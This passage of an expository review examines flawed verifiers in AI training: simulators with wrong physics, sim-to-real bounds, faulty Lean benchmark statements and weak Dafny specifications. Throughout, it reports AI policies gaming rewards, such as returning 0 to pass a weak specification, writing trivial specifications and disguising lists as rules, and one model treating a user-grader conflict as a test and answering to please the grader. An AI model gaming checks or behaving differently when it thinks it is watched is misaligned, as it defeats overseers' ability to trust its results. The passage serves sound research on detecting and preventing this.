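Fine-tuning on invented documents can give a model false beliefs that behave much like its other knowledge. Højmark and colleagues cite a study by Slocum and colleagues (2025) in which implanted claims affected indirectly related tasks, survived hostile questioning, and were represented in the network much like true facts. A language model that already knows about drag could therefore still acquire a false belief about it.

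Højmark and colleagues used about 4,600 documents for each invented world, some 10 million tokens that described it and gave supporting reasons, whereas a verifier returns a single number. But reinforcement learning makes the whole accepted output more likely, including its reasoning. If the policy often writes that air resistance is negligible before answering 3.03 seconds, training reinforces that sentence along with the answer, which somewhat resembles training on false documents. If the reasoning contains only the formula, there is less reason to think that training produces a false belief.

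Implanted beliefs can also be shallower than they appear. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues' models reliably gave the implanted answer when asked directly but often failed to use it in practical tasks. Changes to the training helped, though the facts still rarely came up in some settings. Asking a policy whether air slows a ball would therefore, by itself, be a poor test of its beliefs.

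For well-known physics, training on wrong verdicts seems more likely to produce a habit or playing to the verifier than a general false belief, because language models have read about drag in many contexts that the falling-ball tasks don't cover. In a specialized field where a language model knows little beyond the standard approximation, the verifier's account of the domain may be the only one it has.

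### Measurements that could decide

Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to physics. One copy of the trained policy would read documents in which the grader uses vacuum times and users want measured ones, and the other would read the reverse. If each copy's answer for the light ball matched the kind of time its documents attributed to the grader, the policy would be tailoring its answers to the verifier. If both copies kept answering 3.03 seconds, questions about impact speeds and parachutes could help distinguish a false belief from a habit. Researchers would also have to put these questions to the untrained model and to one trained against a verifier that includes drag, because a model may neglect drag for reasons unrelated to the verifier.

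Tracing how the network produces the answer, as Anthropic did with the triangle, might also show whether the answer comes from the wording of the question or from a calculation. If the network represents the ball's terminal speed while the policy writes 3.03 seconds, that would be evidence against a false belief, though it would not show that the policy was trying to satisfy anyone.

A policy that gives whatever answers it expects the verifier to reward could still defeat tests of its behaviour. One model that Højmark and colleagues examined recognized the conflict between users and grader as a test, and sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that. Such a policy might answer 3.60 seconds in an audit and 3.03 elsewhere. Its stated confidence would help little, since training can shape that too. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which its later model Claude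 Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

None of these studies trained a policy against a verifier with wrong physics and then tested its knowledge elsewhere, so they don't settle which of the three explanations is right. More than one may apply to the same policy, and their balance may change during training. The late version of o3 responded much more strongly to beliefs about its grader than the early version did. A policy could likewise leave out drag from habit at first and later because the answer passes, so researchers would need to test several versions from the same run.

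## Simulators with inaccurate physics

The falling-ball verifier checks a single number. Engineers more often use simulators to train policies that act over time, such as programs that control robots. The policy chooses an action, the simulator calculates the next state, and a reward function scores it. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. The reward function may be correct, for example giving a reward of 1 when a nail is fully in a board, but it will still reward failure if the simulator wrongly calculates that the nail is in. The policy's actions also affect which states occur, so training can steer it towards states that the simulator gets wrong.

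### Where simulated physics is weakest

Physics engines divide time into steps. Many update an object's velocity first and then move the object at the new velocity for the whole step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, this places a ball that has fallen for three seconds about 15 centimetres too low. Shorter steps reduce the error, but the falling ball is always placed too low.

Contact between objects is hard to simulate. A ball moving at 30 metres per second covers 30 centimetres in a time step of a hundredth of a second, so an engine that checks for collisions only at the end of each step can let it pass through a thin wall. When objects touch, the forces between them rise and fall within thousandths of a second and depend on shape, stiffness and friction, which engineers seldom know precisely. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives contact as its example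 of what simulators often leave unmodelled. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) lists ground contact, joint limits and turbulent drag among the places where small changes have the sharpest effects.

### Engine faults and wrong models

The best-known exploits come from a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI built in the physics engine MuJoCo and described in 2020. One team of agents earned reward for staying hidden and the other for finding them, in a playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, includes an account of the game. The table sorts three exploits from that game and two from other games by cause.

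| What the policy did | Why it worked | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever | The playground had no edge | Wrong model: a missing boundary |
| Seekers climbed onto a box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter | Agents could push themselves along without touching the ground | Wrong model: a false law of motion |
| Hiders pushed ramps out through the playground's walls | At certain angles, the contact calculation let one solid body pass through another | Engine fault |
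| An agent playing a neural network's imitation of the game Doom moved so that monsters never fired | The network predicted wrongly in unfamiliar states | Wrong model, learned from data |
| StarCraft II units walked out of the area where the policy controlled them | The game's built-in AI took over and fought well | Software fault |

Dharna and colleagues describe the hide-and-seek exploits as bugs in the physics simulator, but the exploits need different repairs. A better contact calculation could keep the ramps inside the play area. Even a perfect physics engine would still allow box surfing, because the simulator defines agents as able to exert a force with nothing to push against. The Doom network also ran as intended, and its errors came from what it had learned about the game.

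Strange behaviour does not always mean the physics is wrong. In another account, researchers removed a rule that ended a simulated humanoid's attempt when its torso dropped too low. The humanoid fell over at once and slid forward on its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. A real robot might manage this too, depending on the friction between its hips and the floor. The collection can't show how common exploits are, because its editors chose accounts that were surprising.

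### A policy that failed on a real robot

Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a policy to make a robot arm push a puck from the middle of a table to its edge. The policy solved the task in their simulator, where they had varied the table's friction and added noise to the measured positions. It failed on the real arm. They then continued training it on the arm, and it still failed in all six runs.

A second method used the same simulator only to learn how to explore, and it succeeded in all six runs. If the two methods were equally good, a split this extreme would occur by chance less than once in 400 experiments. The study does not identify which part of the simulated physics was wrong, so engineers can't tell from it whether to improve the simulation of friction, contact or timing.

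### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma limits how much reward a policy can lose in moving from a simulator to reality. Suppose a task lasts H steps and pays between 0 and 1 at each step. For every state and action, the simulator and the real world each give a probability distribution over the next state. Wagenmaker and colleagues compare the two by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. If this distance never exceeds ε, then

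V_real(best policy in simulation) ≥ V_real(best policy in reality) − 2H²ε,

where V_real is a policy's average total reward in the real world.

The square comes from multiplying two bounds. A simulated run and a real one can diverge with probability at most ε at each step, so the probability that they diverge at some point is at most Hε. Once they diverge, their total rewards can differ by at most H. A policy's simulated and real values therefore differ by at most H²ε. The factor of 2 appears because the simulator can underestimate the value of the policy that is best in reality and overestimate the value of the policy that scores best in simulation, each by up to H²ε.

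The puck policy made eight decisions a second, so a ten-second push would take 80 steps and could earn a total reward of at most 80. The lemma then limits the loss to 12,800ε, which is 12.8 when ε is 0.1%. Once ε exceeds about 0.6%, the limit is larger than the maximum reward and no longer constrains the loss.

The choice of distance matters even more. If a simulator predicts with certainty that a ball will be one millimetre from its true position, the total variation distance is 1, the same as for an error of a kilometre. With this distance, the lemma gives no useful bound for a deterministic simulator that leaves out drag. For continuous motion, Dann and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a one-millimetre error counts as one millimetre. Their guarantee requires that nearby states lead to similar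 future rewards. Contact can break this condition, since a one-millimetre difference may determine whether a ball clears a wall.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the lemma in the L1 norm, which is twice the total variation distance, and finds the same quadratic growth with the length of the task. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a version that is tight, including its constants, so a better general guarantee would need further assumptions. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the largest error with the average error over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the simulator. This version is the most informative about training because the average can rise as the policy reaches different states.

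### Why the winner in simulation is overrated

The lemma allows for errors in both directions, but picking the policy with the highest estimate favours overestimates. Suppose ten policies have the same true value, and the simulator's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is about 1.54 too high on average, because the winner's error is usually positive. This average overestimate rises to 2.51 with 100 policies and 3.24 with 1,000, so searching over more policies makes the winner's score less trustworthy.

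Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. They write ξ for one set of physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, and J(θ, ξ) for the average reward of a policy with parameters θ in a world with those values. Engineers draw n sets and score each policy by its average over them, Ĵ_n(θ). The bias is

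E[max Ĵ_n(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0,

where both maxima are over θ. It cannot be negative. In every draw, the winner scores at least as high as the truly best policy, and the truly best policy's score is right on average.

Drawing more parameter sets reduces the bias. If the error in each of the ten policies' scores is the average of 25 independent errors, its standard deviation falls to 0.2, and the winner's score is too high by an average of only 0.31. But real errors are rarely independent. If leaving out drag added the same amount to every policy's score, the simulator would still rank the policies correctly.

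The larger limitation is that "true value" here means the average over the simulator's own range of parameters. Muratore and colleagues assume that the real system belongs to that range. If every simulated world lacks drag, averaging over a million of them removes the selection bias but none of the error caused by omitting drag. Other approximate calculations, including those in chemistry, have the same limitation.

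### Domain randomization

Engineers often respond to uncertain physics by training in many simulated worlds at once, a method called domain randomization. It works as follows.

1. Engineers choose the parameters they are unsure of, such as masses, friction and time delays, and set a range for each.
2. The software draws a random value for each parameter.
3. The policy acts in a simulator with those values, and the reward function scores the result.
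4. The training algorithm raises the policy's average reward over many such draws.
5. Engineers run the finished policy on the real machine.

A trick that depends on one exact value of friction fails in most of the randomized simulators, so training no longer favours it. Muratore and colleagues used only randomized simulators to train policies to balance a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart, and the policies worked on the real equipment without further training. Their algorithm stops training once it estimates that the policy no longer depends much on the particular simulators it was trained in.

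Randomizing a simulator's parameters can't add a force that the simulator leaves out. Suppose engineers know that the vacuum formula sometimes gives the wrong fall time, so they vary gravity between 9.6 and 10.0 m/s². The simulated times for a 45-metre drop then range from 3.00 to 3.06 seconds, but the light ball takes 3.60 seconds. Widening the range to include 6.9 m/s² would produce the right time for that drop. For a 12-metre drop, however, the same value gives 1.86 seconds when the light ball takes 1.64, so no single value of gravity reproduces the effect of drag at both heights.

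The puck experiment may be such a case, since Wagenmaker and colleagues assume that no setting of a simulator's parameters matches reality. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) adjusts the range of simulator parameters based on how well policies perform on the real system. This method could find the most useful value of gravity for a given set of drops, but it could not add the missing drag term.

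Policies trained in inaccurate simulators can still succeed in reality. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) credits deliberately "wrong" and varied simulators with dramatic progress in transferring policies to reality. Feedback is one likely reason, since a robot that sees the puck lag behind can push further, whatever the cause of the lag. A policy that submits a finished answer, such as a fall time, cannot correct itself this way.

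### Training a simulator against its exploiters

Engineers can also improve the simulator where policies exploit it. They usually fit a learned simulator to recorded data by minimizing its average prediction error. That average can be small even if the simulator is badly wrong in a few states that a policy could learn to visit repeatedly. Dann and colleagues instead look for the simulator that minimizes

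max |V_real(π) − V_sim(π)|,

where the maximum is over policies π. In other words, they want no policy's simulated value to be far from its real one.

Checking every policy is impossible, so Dann and colleagues train one to find the simulator's errors. A second network, the critic, learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, which provides an estimate of the simulator's error for each state and action. That estimate is the error-seeking policy's reward, so the policy goes where the simulator is least accurate. The software records what really happens there, retrains the simulator on that data, and repeats the process. Dann and colleagues prove that the largest gap between a policy's real and simulated value is at most a constant times the total error that the best error-seeking policy can collect.

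In five control environments, the method reduced prediction error in the sensitive regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary fitting. Average error also fell in four of the five. In the other, a pendulum, average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081. This tradeoff is worthwhile if policies exploit the sensitive region.

In a separate test, new policies were trained entirely inside the learned simulators. They came close to the best possible reward on all four tasks when the simulator was trained with the new method, but failed on three when it was trained conventionally.

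The "real world" in all these experiments was a simulation, so the researchers could collect a million steps from it without breaking anything. On a physical robot, an error-seeking policy would visit the least predictable states, which may also be the most dangerous. The guarantee also fails if the data do not cover the states visited by policies that exploit the simulator. Where nobody can collect such data, engineers may have to rely on checks that detect when a simulation has left its valid range.

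### Using a wrong simulator only to explore

Wagenmaker and colleagues could not make their simulator accurate, but they could still use it to train policies that collect useful data on the real robot arm. Pushing a puck to the edge of a table takes precise movements, but bumping into it in various ways does not, and the data from those bumps show how the real puck moves. They trained 15 exploratory policies in simulation, rewarding them both for progress on the task and for behaving differently from one another. They then ran these policies on the real arm and trained a new policy on the resulting data. This method succeeded in all six runs.

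The simulator still influences which actions the robot tries, but the reward now depends on how the real puck moves, as recorded by a camera. An error in the simulated friction can waste some attempts, but it can't make a failed push count as a success.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this approach can find a policy as close to the best as desired if the simulator's error is below a fixed threshold. The number of real trials needed grows polynomially with the length of the task. Transferring the simulator's best policy and adding random actions needs exponentially many trials in the worst case. The proof covers a restricted class of environments, and its polynomial contains the sixteenth power of the task's length, so the robot experiment is better evidence that the method is practical.

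AI systems can also exploit rewards measured in the real world. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm configured a physical circuit to generate a steady 25 kHz signal. The algorithm instead produced a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. The score covered only two milliseconds at a time, too short to reveal that the output was unstable.

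### Language models trained on simulated answers

Prabhudesai and colleagues rewarded language models for matching MuJoCo's answers to mechanics problems, and they report gains on other physics questions as well as Physics Olympiad problems. After 200 training steps on about 6,400 simulated questions, their 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4% to 52.3% on mechanics questions from JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian university entrance examination. A newer 30-billion-parameter model improved from 35.6% to 40.0% on the Olympiad problems. Other researchers had trained a model from the same family on more than 5,000 curated physics questions, and it scored 38.6% on those problems.

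Some of the improvement probably comes from general practice in calculation. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained their smallest model on mathematics problems alone, its Olympiad score rose from 5.7% to 10.0%, compared with 13.2% after training on simulated physics. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on simulated physics also gained 4.4 points on a mathematics benchmark. Careful algebra is useful whether or not a simulator includes drag, which may explain why training on an inaccurate simulator can still improve a model.

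Like the Olympiad scores, these results do not show whether the simulator matches real motion. If a scene leaves out drag, the reward would count a shuttlecock's measured fall time as wrong.

### Rewarding videos for constant acceleration

Video generators often produce objects that float or change speed for no reason. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, trained one with a penalty based on Newton's second law. If the forces on an object do not change, its acceleration is constant, and its velocity changes by the same amount from each frame to the next. A separate network estimates the movement φ_t between frame t and the following one, and the penalty is the squared size of

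φ_{t+1} − 2φ_t + φ_{t−1},

which is zero for constant acceleration.

The penalty is also zero if nothing moves. When Le and colleagues used it alone, the generator learned to make objects vanish. They added a second penalty for departing from the appearance of a simulated reference video, which kept the objects in view. Acceleration error, the measure closest to the reward, fell by 23.8% with the first penalty alone, even though objects vanished, but by only 8.5% with both.

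With both penalties, the error in objects' positions fell by 12.4% and the error in their velocities by 5.9%. The gains persisted for faster throws, steeper ramps and other conditions outside the training range, where the acceleration error fell by 16.1%. All the test videos came from a simulator with a fixed camera and showed five kinds of motion: falling, two kinds of throw, and sliding up or down a ramp.

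Many real motions do not have constant acceleration. The table gives the change the formula would measure at the videos' 16 frames per second, converted to metres per second.

| Motion | Change measured by the formula |
|---|---|
| Ball falling in a vacuum | 0 |
| Light ball falling through air, at 10 m/s | 0.014 m/s |
| Ball hitting the floor at 5 m/s and rebounding at 4 m/s | up to 9 m/s, depending on when in the frame it hits |

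Because the penalty squares these values, a single bounce can be penalized hundreds of thousands of times as heavily as a frame of drag. The reward would therefore barely change if air resistance were missing, but it would strongly discourage realistic impacts. It would also penalize a swinging pendulum, a braking car, a ball struck by a bat, and steady motion filmed by a shaking camera.

Even the free-fall videos may contain such a case. A drop from the greatest training height, 1.5 metres, lasts about 0.55 seconds, but each video lasts two seconds. Unless the object falls out of view, the video also shows it landing, and the penalty treats a correct landing as an error.

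## Formal proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof, without the rounding errors or time steps of a simulator. A reward based on one can still be wrong, because a proof establishes only one particular statement, and the person or language model that wrote the statement may have made a mistake.

### What a proof checker certifies

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement, which lists hypotheses and a conclusion, and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows logically. If the kernel accepts the proof, the conclusion holds in every case that satisfies the hypotheses. For example, someone could prove in Lean that an object starting at rest with constant acceleration g falls a height h in a time of √(2h/g). The proof would be correct, but the theorem would not apply to the light ball, because drag changes that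 ball's acceleration.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) divides the use of Lean for testing AI systems into five steps. Someone poses a problem in ordinary language, someone formalizes it, the AI system writes a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and other software turns the verdict into a score. The kernel's guarantee covers only the fourth step, checking the proof.

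Errors can enter as early as the informal problem statement. One benchmark problem gives the general solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting u turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the left side should be u + x√3. A faithful translation into Lean would preserve this mistake. If a theorem describes a processor or a game, its definitions also have to match the real processor or game, and Lean's kernel cannot check that they do.

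The software around the kernel can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a command called `apply?` could make Lean report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. At least three proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Srivastava and Aggarwal's claim that a model cannot trick a proof checker is therefore more accurate for the kernel than for the whole program. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, but updating Lean does not correct a wrong statement.

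### How a statement goes wrong

A formal statement can be too weak, like the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies, or it can misstate the problem so that correct solutions fail. The examples below come from Ammanamanchi and colleagues' collection, except where noted.

A competition problem asks for a proof that 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them. An early Lean version left out the hypothesis that the points are distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the formal statement is false and has no proof.

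It can be hard to judge whether a theorem needs a hypothesis. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also list a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. They say the theorem needs this condition, but it holds in any dimension given the axiom of choice, which Lean provides, so the omission made the statement more general without making it false.

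**Contradictory hypotheses.** Another problem concerns an infinite sequence of letters that repeats with minimal period N. The Lean version expressed "minimal" by requiring that no number below N be a period. But zero is below N, and every sequence has period zero, because shifting it by zero places changes nothing. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, so any conclusion can be proved from them. A prover can earn the reward by deriving the contradiction, without working on the intended problem.

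Some formal statements use the wrong number type. Lean's natural numbers include zero, but many problems are about positive integers. One problem assumes that for every positive integer n, the sum of a sequence's terms a_d over the divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. The Lean version also lets n be zero. Lean's library gives zero an empty set of divisors, so the hypothesis for n = 0 becomes 0 = 1, another contradiction.

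**Subtraction and division.** A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so its designers had to choose values where mathematicians would call the result undefined. For example, 2 − 3 = 0 in the natural numbers, and 2/0 = 0 in the real numbers. These conventions can change the meaning of a statement unless it rules out the cases they affect.

One problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The table shows how N changes when Lean calculates with natural numbers.

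| b | Ordinary value of b² − 4b + 5 | Lean's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

M contains 2, 5, 10 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of these and also 1, so M is a subset of N. In the Lean version, N lacks 2 and is instead a subset of M, so the true answer cannot be proved. If a policy were also rewarded for disproofs, it would be rewarded here for refuting a true claim.

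Division can have the opposite effect. No real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, but a prover who has to show in Lean that one exists can give x = 0.

A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires solvers to prove an inequality and find the cases in which the two sides are equal. A widely used Lean version includes only the inequality. This is an ordinary weak specification, since the verifier accepts complete solutions but also accepts proofs that omit the equality cases.

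### Faults in benchmarks and in an open problem

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for such faults and ran them on 13 published versions of five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. The programs produced 4,833 findings. Lean could certify 398 of them, for example with a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other.

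Neither number is an error rate. Seven of the 13 versions are variants of miniF2F, so one fault can count several times. The program may also report a finding only because it couldn't prove that a denominator is nonzero, although the statement guarantees it in some other way. Some of the certified problems are not mistranslations. ProverBench accounts for 208 of them, apparently because 199 of its statements are entered as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A prover could "prove" such a statement by citing it. The counts also leave out statements that are sensible mathematics but don't match the original problem, because the programs can't detect them.

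Faults in the formal statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written. Two AI provers that had solved none of the originals then solved three and two of the corrected versions. The original ProofNet contains weakened statements, and scores fell when the researchers tested provers on a corrected version. A benchmark's average score can therefore look reasonable even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong.

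An expert can compare the formal statement of a solved problem with the known solution, but can't do this for an open problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Problem 124 from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Work on the same database also exposed errors in the formal statements of two other problems. Problem 56 was missing a hypothesis, and Problem 480 required m to be nonzero instead of n.

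In these cases the AI system helped mathematicians find the mistakes, because people read the results and a trivial proof of an open problem is suspicious. During training nobody reads most of the proofs, so the policy usually receives its reward without anyone noticing the mistake.

### Policies trained on weak specifications

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives a clear example of training against faulty specifications. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs from formal specifications in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. The verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Programs that passed verification earned full reward, and those that compiled but failed verification earned partial reward.

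The average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 over 430 training steps. Tan then read the model's outputs for the five validation tasks that his software had logged. The specification of one task required only that the result be at least zero:

`ensures result >= 0`

The policy's program returned 0 for every input. The verifier correctly accepted it as meeting the specification, but the program did not solve the task.

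In another task, the specification included a function that calculated the remaining area of a farm, and the policy's program called that function. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, but the program gives the right answer, so the specification is neither weak nor false. It contains the solution, and the output is wrong only if the designer wanted the policy to work out the calculation itself.

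Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate tasks for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it revealed. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger collection. In a new run on these tasks, the reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097 by the end.

The difference between 0.581 and 0.247 can't be read as the share of reward that came from hacking, because the filter also removed easy tasks, the new tasks came from more sources, and the policy had to write its answers in a different format. Five logged tasks are also too few to show how much of the first run's reward was undeserved, though they do show that a policy will use a weak specification when it encounters one.

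A later run with a 30-billion-parameter model reached a pass rate of 31.1%. The model had up to four attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts. Because the model, the reward and the number of attempts all changed, the result doesn't show which change helped. In the validation outputs that Tan logged, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt, so the model had hardly learned to repair its programs.

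*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) reversed the task by training a policy to write a specification for a given program. At first, the policy earned reward for specifications that compiled and that the Dafny verifier could prove. It learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and add trivial ones, such as a guarantee that 500 is at most 5,000. The share of specifications that passed verification rose, while the share at least as strong as a reference specification kept falling.

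The verifier had no information about how strong a specification should be, so Yan and colleagues added a reward for strength. A precondition is a requirement on a program's input, and a postcondition is a guarantee about its output. To earn the new reward, a specification had to pass two tests:

- reference precondition ⇒ new precondition
- reference precondition ⇒ (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)

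This reward requires the new specification to allow every input that the reference allows and to guarantee at least as much about the output. With it, the quality of the specifications stopped falling. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures after training with this reward and found that only four were trivial specifications, although 60 were still too weak.

This solution depends on the reference specifications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, and the Dafny verifier checked only that the programs satisfied them. If a reference specification is too weak, the new reward accepts specifications that are just as weak.

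The label-listing policies that Gupta and Joshi describe come from a third study, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). In its tasks, a model sees eastbound and westbound trains with various cars and must give a logical rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains one by one, which the ordinary verifier accepts. GPT-5 sometimes disguised its list as a rule by naming the individual cars that the eastbound trains carried.

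Helff and colleagues detect such lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same output again. Renaming breaks a list of names but doesn't affect a rule about red cars. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the renaming verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. Then the reward kept rising while the score stalled, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

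This is good causal evidence, since the two runs differed only in the verifier. Helff and colleagues' comparison of finished models is less conclusive. The models they believe were not trained with RLVR produced no lists, but two of the three Olmo models trained with it also produced none. The third, a version of one of those two with longer RLVR training, produced 13 lists in 1,000 tasks.

All three studies concern weak checks, under which a policy could still earn the reward by writing the right program, a strong specification or a real rule. None of them trained a policy on specifications that misstated their tasks. If a false statement is unprovable, it may do little damage in training, because every output fails and the policy learns nothing from that group of outputs. False descriptions are more dangerous if some outputs can still pass under them, which is common when a proof concerns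 a machine or an environment.

### Proofs about a modelled environment

Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, built a system that explores an unfamiliar computer game, works out its rules, writes them in Lean and proves what is possible under them. They tested it on two levels that they had made unwinnable. Each action uses up part of a budget, and an exhaustive search of the game program had shown that winning takes at least 19 units on one level and 36 on the other. They set the budgets to 18 and 35.

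The system produced a valid Lean proof of impossibility in all six runs. In two of them, it also proved that winning would take at least 20 units on the first level and at least 47 on the second. Both claims are false for the actual game. On the first level, the system had not accounted for the player's block being able to collect fuel by growing onto it. On the second, it attributed a failed shot to limited range, when terrain had blocked it.

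These models are false, but the proofs are correct. The system also reached the right verdict in both runs, because the levels were unwinnable. With one more unit of budget, the first level would have been winnable, and the same rules would have led to a proof that it was impossible.

In a third run, the system found the correct minimum of 19 even though its rules were wrong and let the block collect fuel where the game does not. The researchers repaired the rules from the two faulty runs and then compared the proofs with the game program. Five of the six arguments held in the real game, but the one from the third run did not.

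Pan, Yuan and colleagues also planted errors on purpose to see which ones their checks would catch.

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Invalid proof certificate | 12 of 12 |
| Wrong rule in the model of the game | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal, or wrong version of the model | 0 of 6 |

The checks caught every error in the reasoning but no errors in the description of the game. A separate audit found six statements with contradictory hypotheses or no starting states, which the kernel alone would have accepted.

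Engineers have found the same pattern in software that people use. CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into processor instructions, with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves what the code does. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed its known bugs and found them all in the unverified parts that the proof relies on. One was a programming bug, a wrong test in the code for copying memory, which produced incorrect programs on four processor families without any warning. Other errors were in the formal description of the processor.

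The clearest of these occurred in CompCert-KVX, a version of the compiler for the KVX processor. The KVX has an instruction that reads from memory and returns 0 if the address is invalid, where an ordinary read would stop the program. The formal description of this instruction also gave 0 for invalid addresses, but it treated every address outside the program's allocated memory blocks as invalid. The processor manages memory in larger pages, so a read just past the end of a block can fall within a valid page and return whatever is stored there. The description was false for these addresses, but all the proofs still succeeded.

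Nobody trained a policy against this description, but suppose someone had, and had rewarded the policy more for faster programs as long as a proof based on the description showed them to be correct. The policy could have written programs that saved work by reading just past the end of a block whenever they needed a zero. The verifier would have accepted these programs, but on a real chip they would have used arbitrary data. Engineers had no reason to write such programs, so, like the foam ball in the timing device, this design would never have appeared in their work.

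Several of CompCert's descriptions also omitted registers (the processor's small internal stores) that certain operations overwrite. Monniaux and Boulmé think these errors never produced a wrong program, because the compiler didn't keep lasting data in those registers. But if an engineer had added a standard optimization that did, the compiler could have produced wrong programs while every proof still passed.

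Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published proofs about a library of C code that many of its products share. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent about a year transferring all 169 of these proofs to a second verification tool and most of them to a third (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021). They found no new bugs in the library but several in the specifications. When they reported these, AWS reviewed its proofs and corrected many similar mistakes.

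The meaning of some AWS specifications also depended on the tool used to check them. They used variables without giving them a value, and the original tool treated each of these as if it could hold any value. Such code has no defined meaning in standard C, so Priya and colleagues had to rewrite it before other tools could check the same claim.

### What people still have to check

These findings also support formal checking. CompCert's verified parts contained no known bugs, and Monniaux and Boulmé put the number found in its releases many orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers. The AWS library passed a second examination. The checks in *Algebraic World Model* rejected every invalid certificate. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, nobody needs to read it, even if it runs to thousands of lines. People have to trust only the kernel, the statement and the definitions that the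 statement uses.

Because these assumptions are written down, people and AI systems can also search them for errors. Pan, Yuan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a game model with one wrong rule and a valid proof based on it, and asked it to find a move for which the game model's prediction was wrong. It succeeded in 17 of 63 runs. When it also received a list of the rules that the proof used, it succeeded in 32 runs, almost as many as when the researchers told it which rule was wrong (35). Physics engines and language-model judges do not provide a list of the assumptions behind their outputs.

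How much this helps depends on the length of the statement and its definitions. A theorem about whole numbers may need three lines and a few standard definitions that thousands of mathematicians have used. CompCert's theorem depends on a formal account of the C language and of each processor CompCert supports. Even experts can disagree about such an account. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, declined to rely on CompCert because he couldn't be certain that its assumptions about C matched those in seL4's proofs.

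Checking statements is also slow. According to Tan, a team of experts formalizing a recent theorem by Peter Scholze needed a month just to translate the statement of the key intermediate result into Lean. Training requires thousands of statements, and language models now write many of them. Language models can also help check statements, but not yet reliably. On 92 benchmark problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected for testing, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

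## Legal rules written as code

Tax offices and benefits agencies already run programs that encode legal rules, and some researchers want to train AI systems against such programs. Like formal proofs, these programs depend on formalization, but law is harder to formalize than most mathematics. It can be unclear how legal terms apply to new cases, and legislatures and courts keep changing the law.

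### From statute to program

Statutes usually give a general rule and then list exceptions to it. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, built a programming language of that name around this pattern. Its basic expression is

(e₁, …, eₙ | j := c),

where c is the default conclusion, j is the condition under which it applies, and e₁ to eₙ are exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. The program looks at the exceptions first:

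- If exactly one exception gives a value, the program returns that value.
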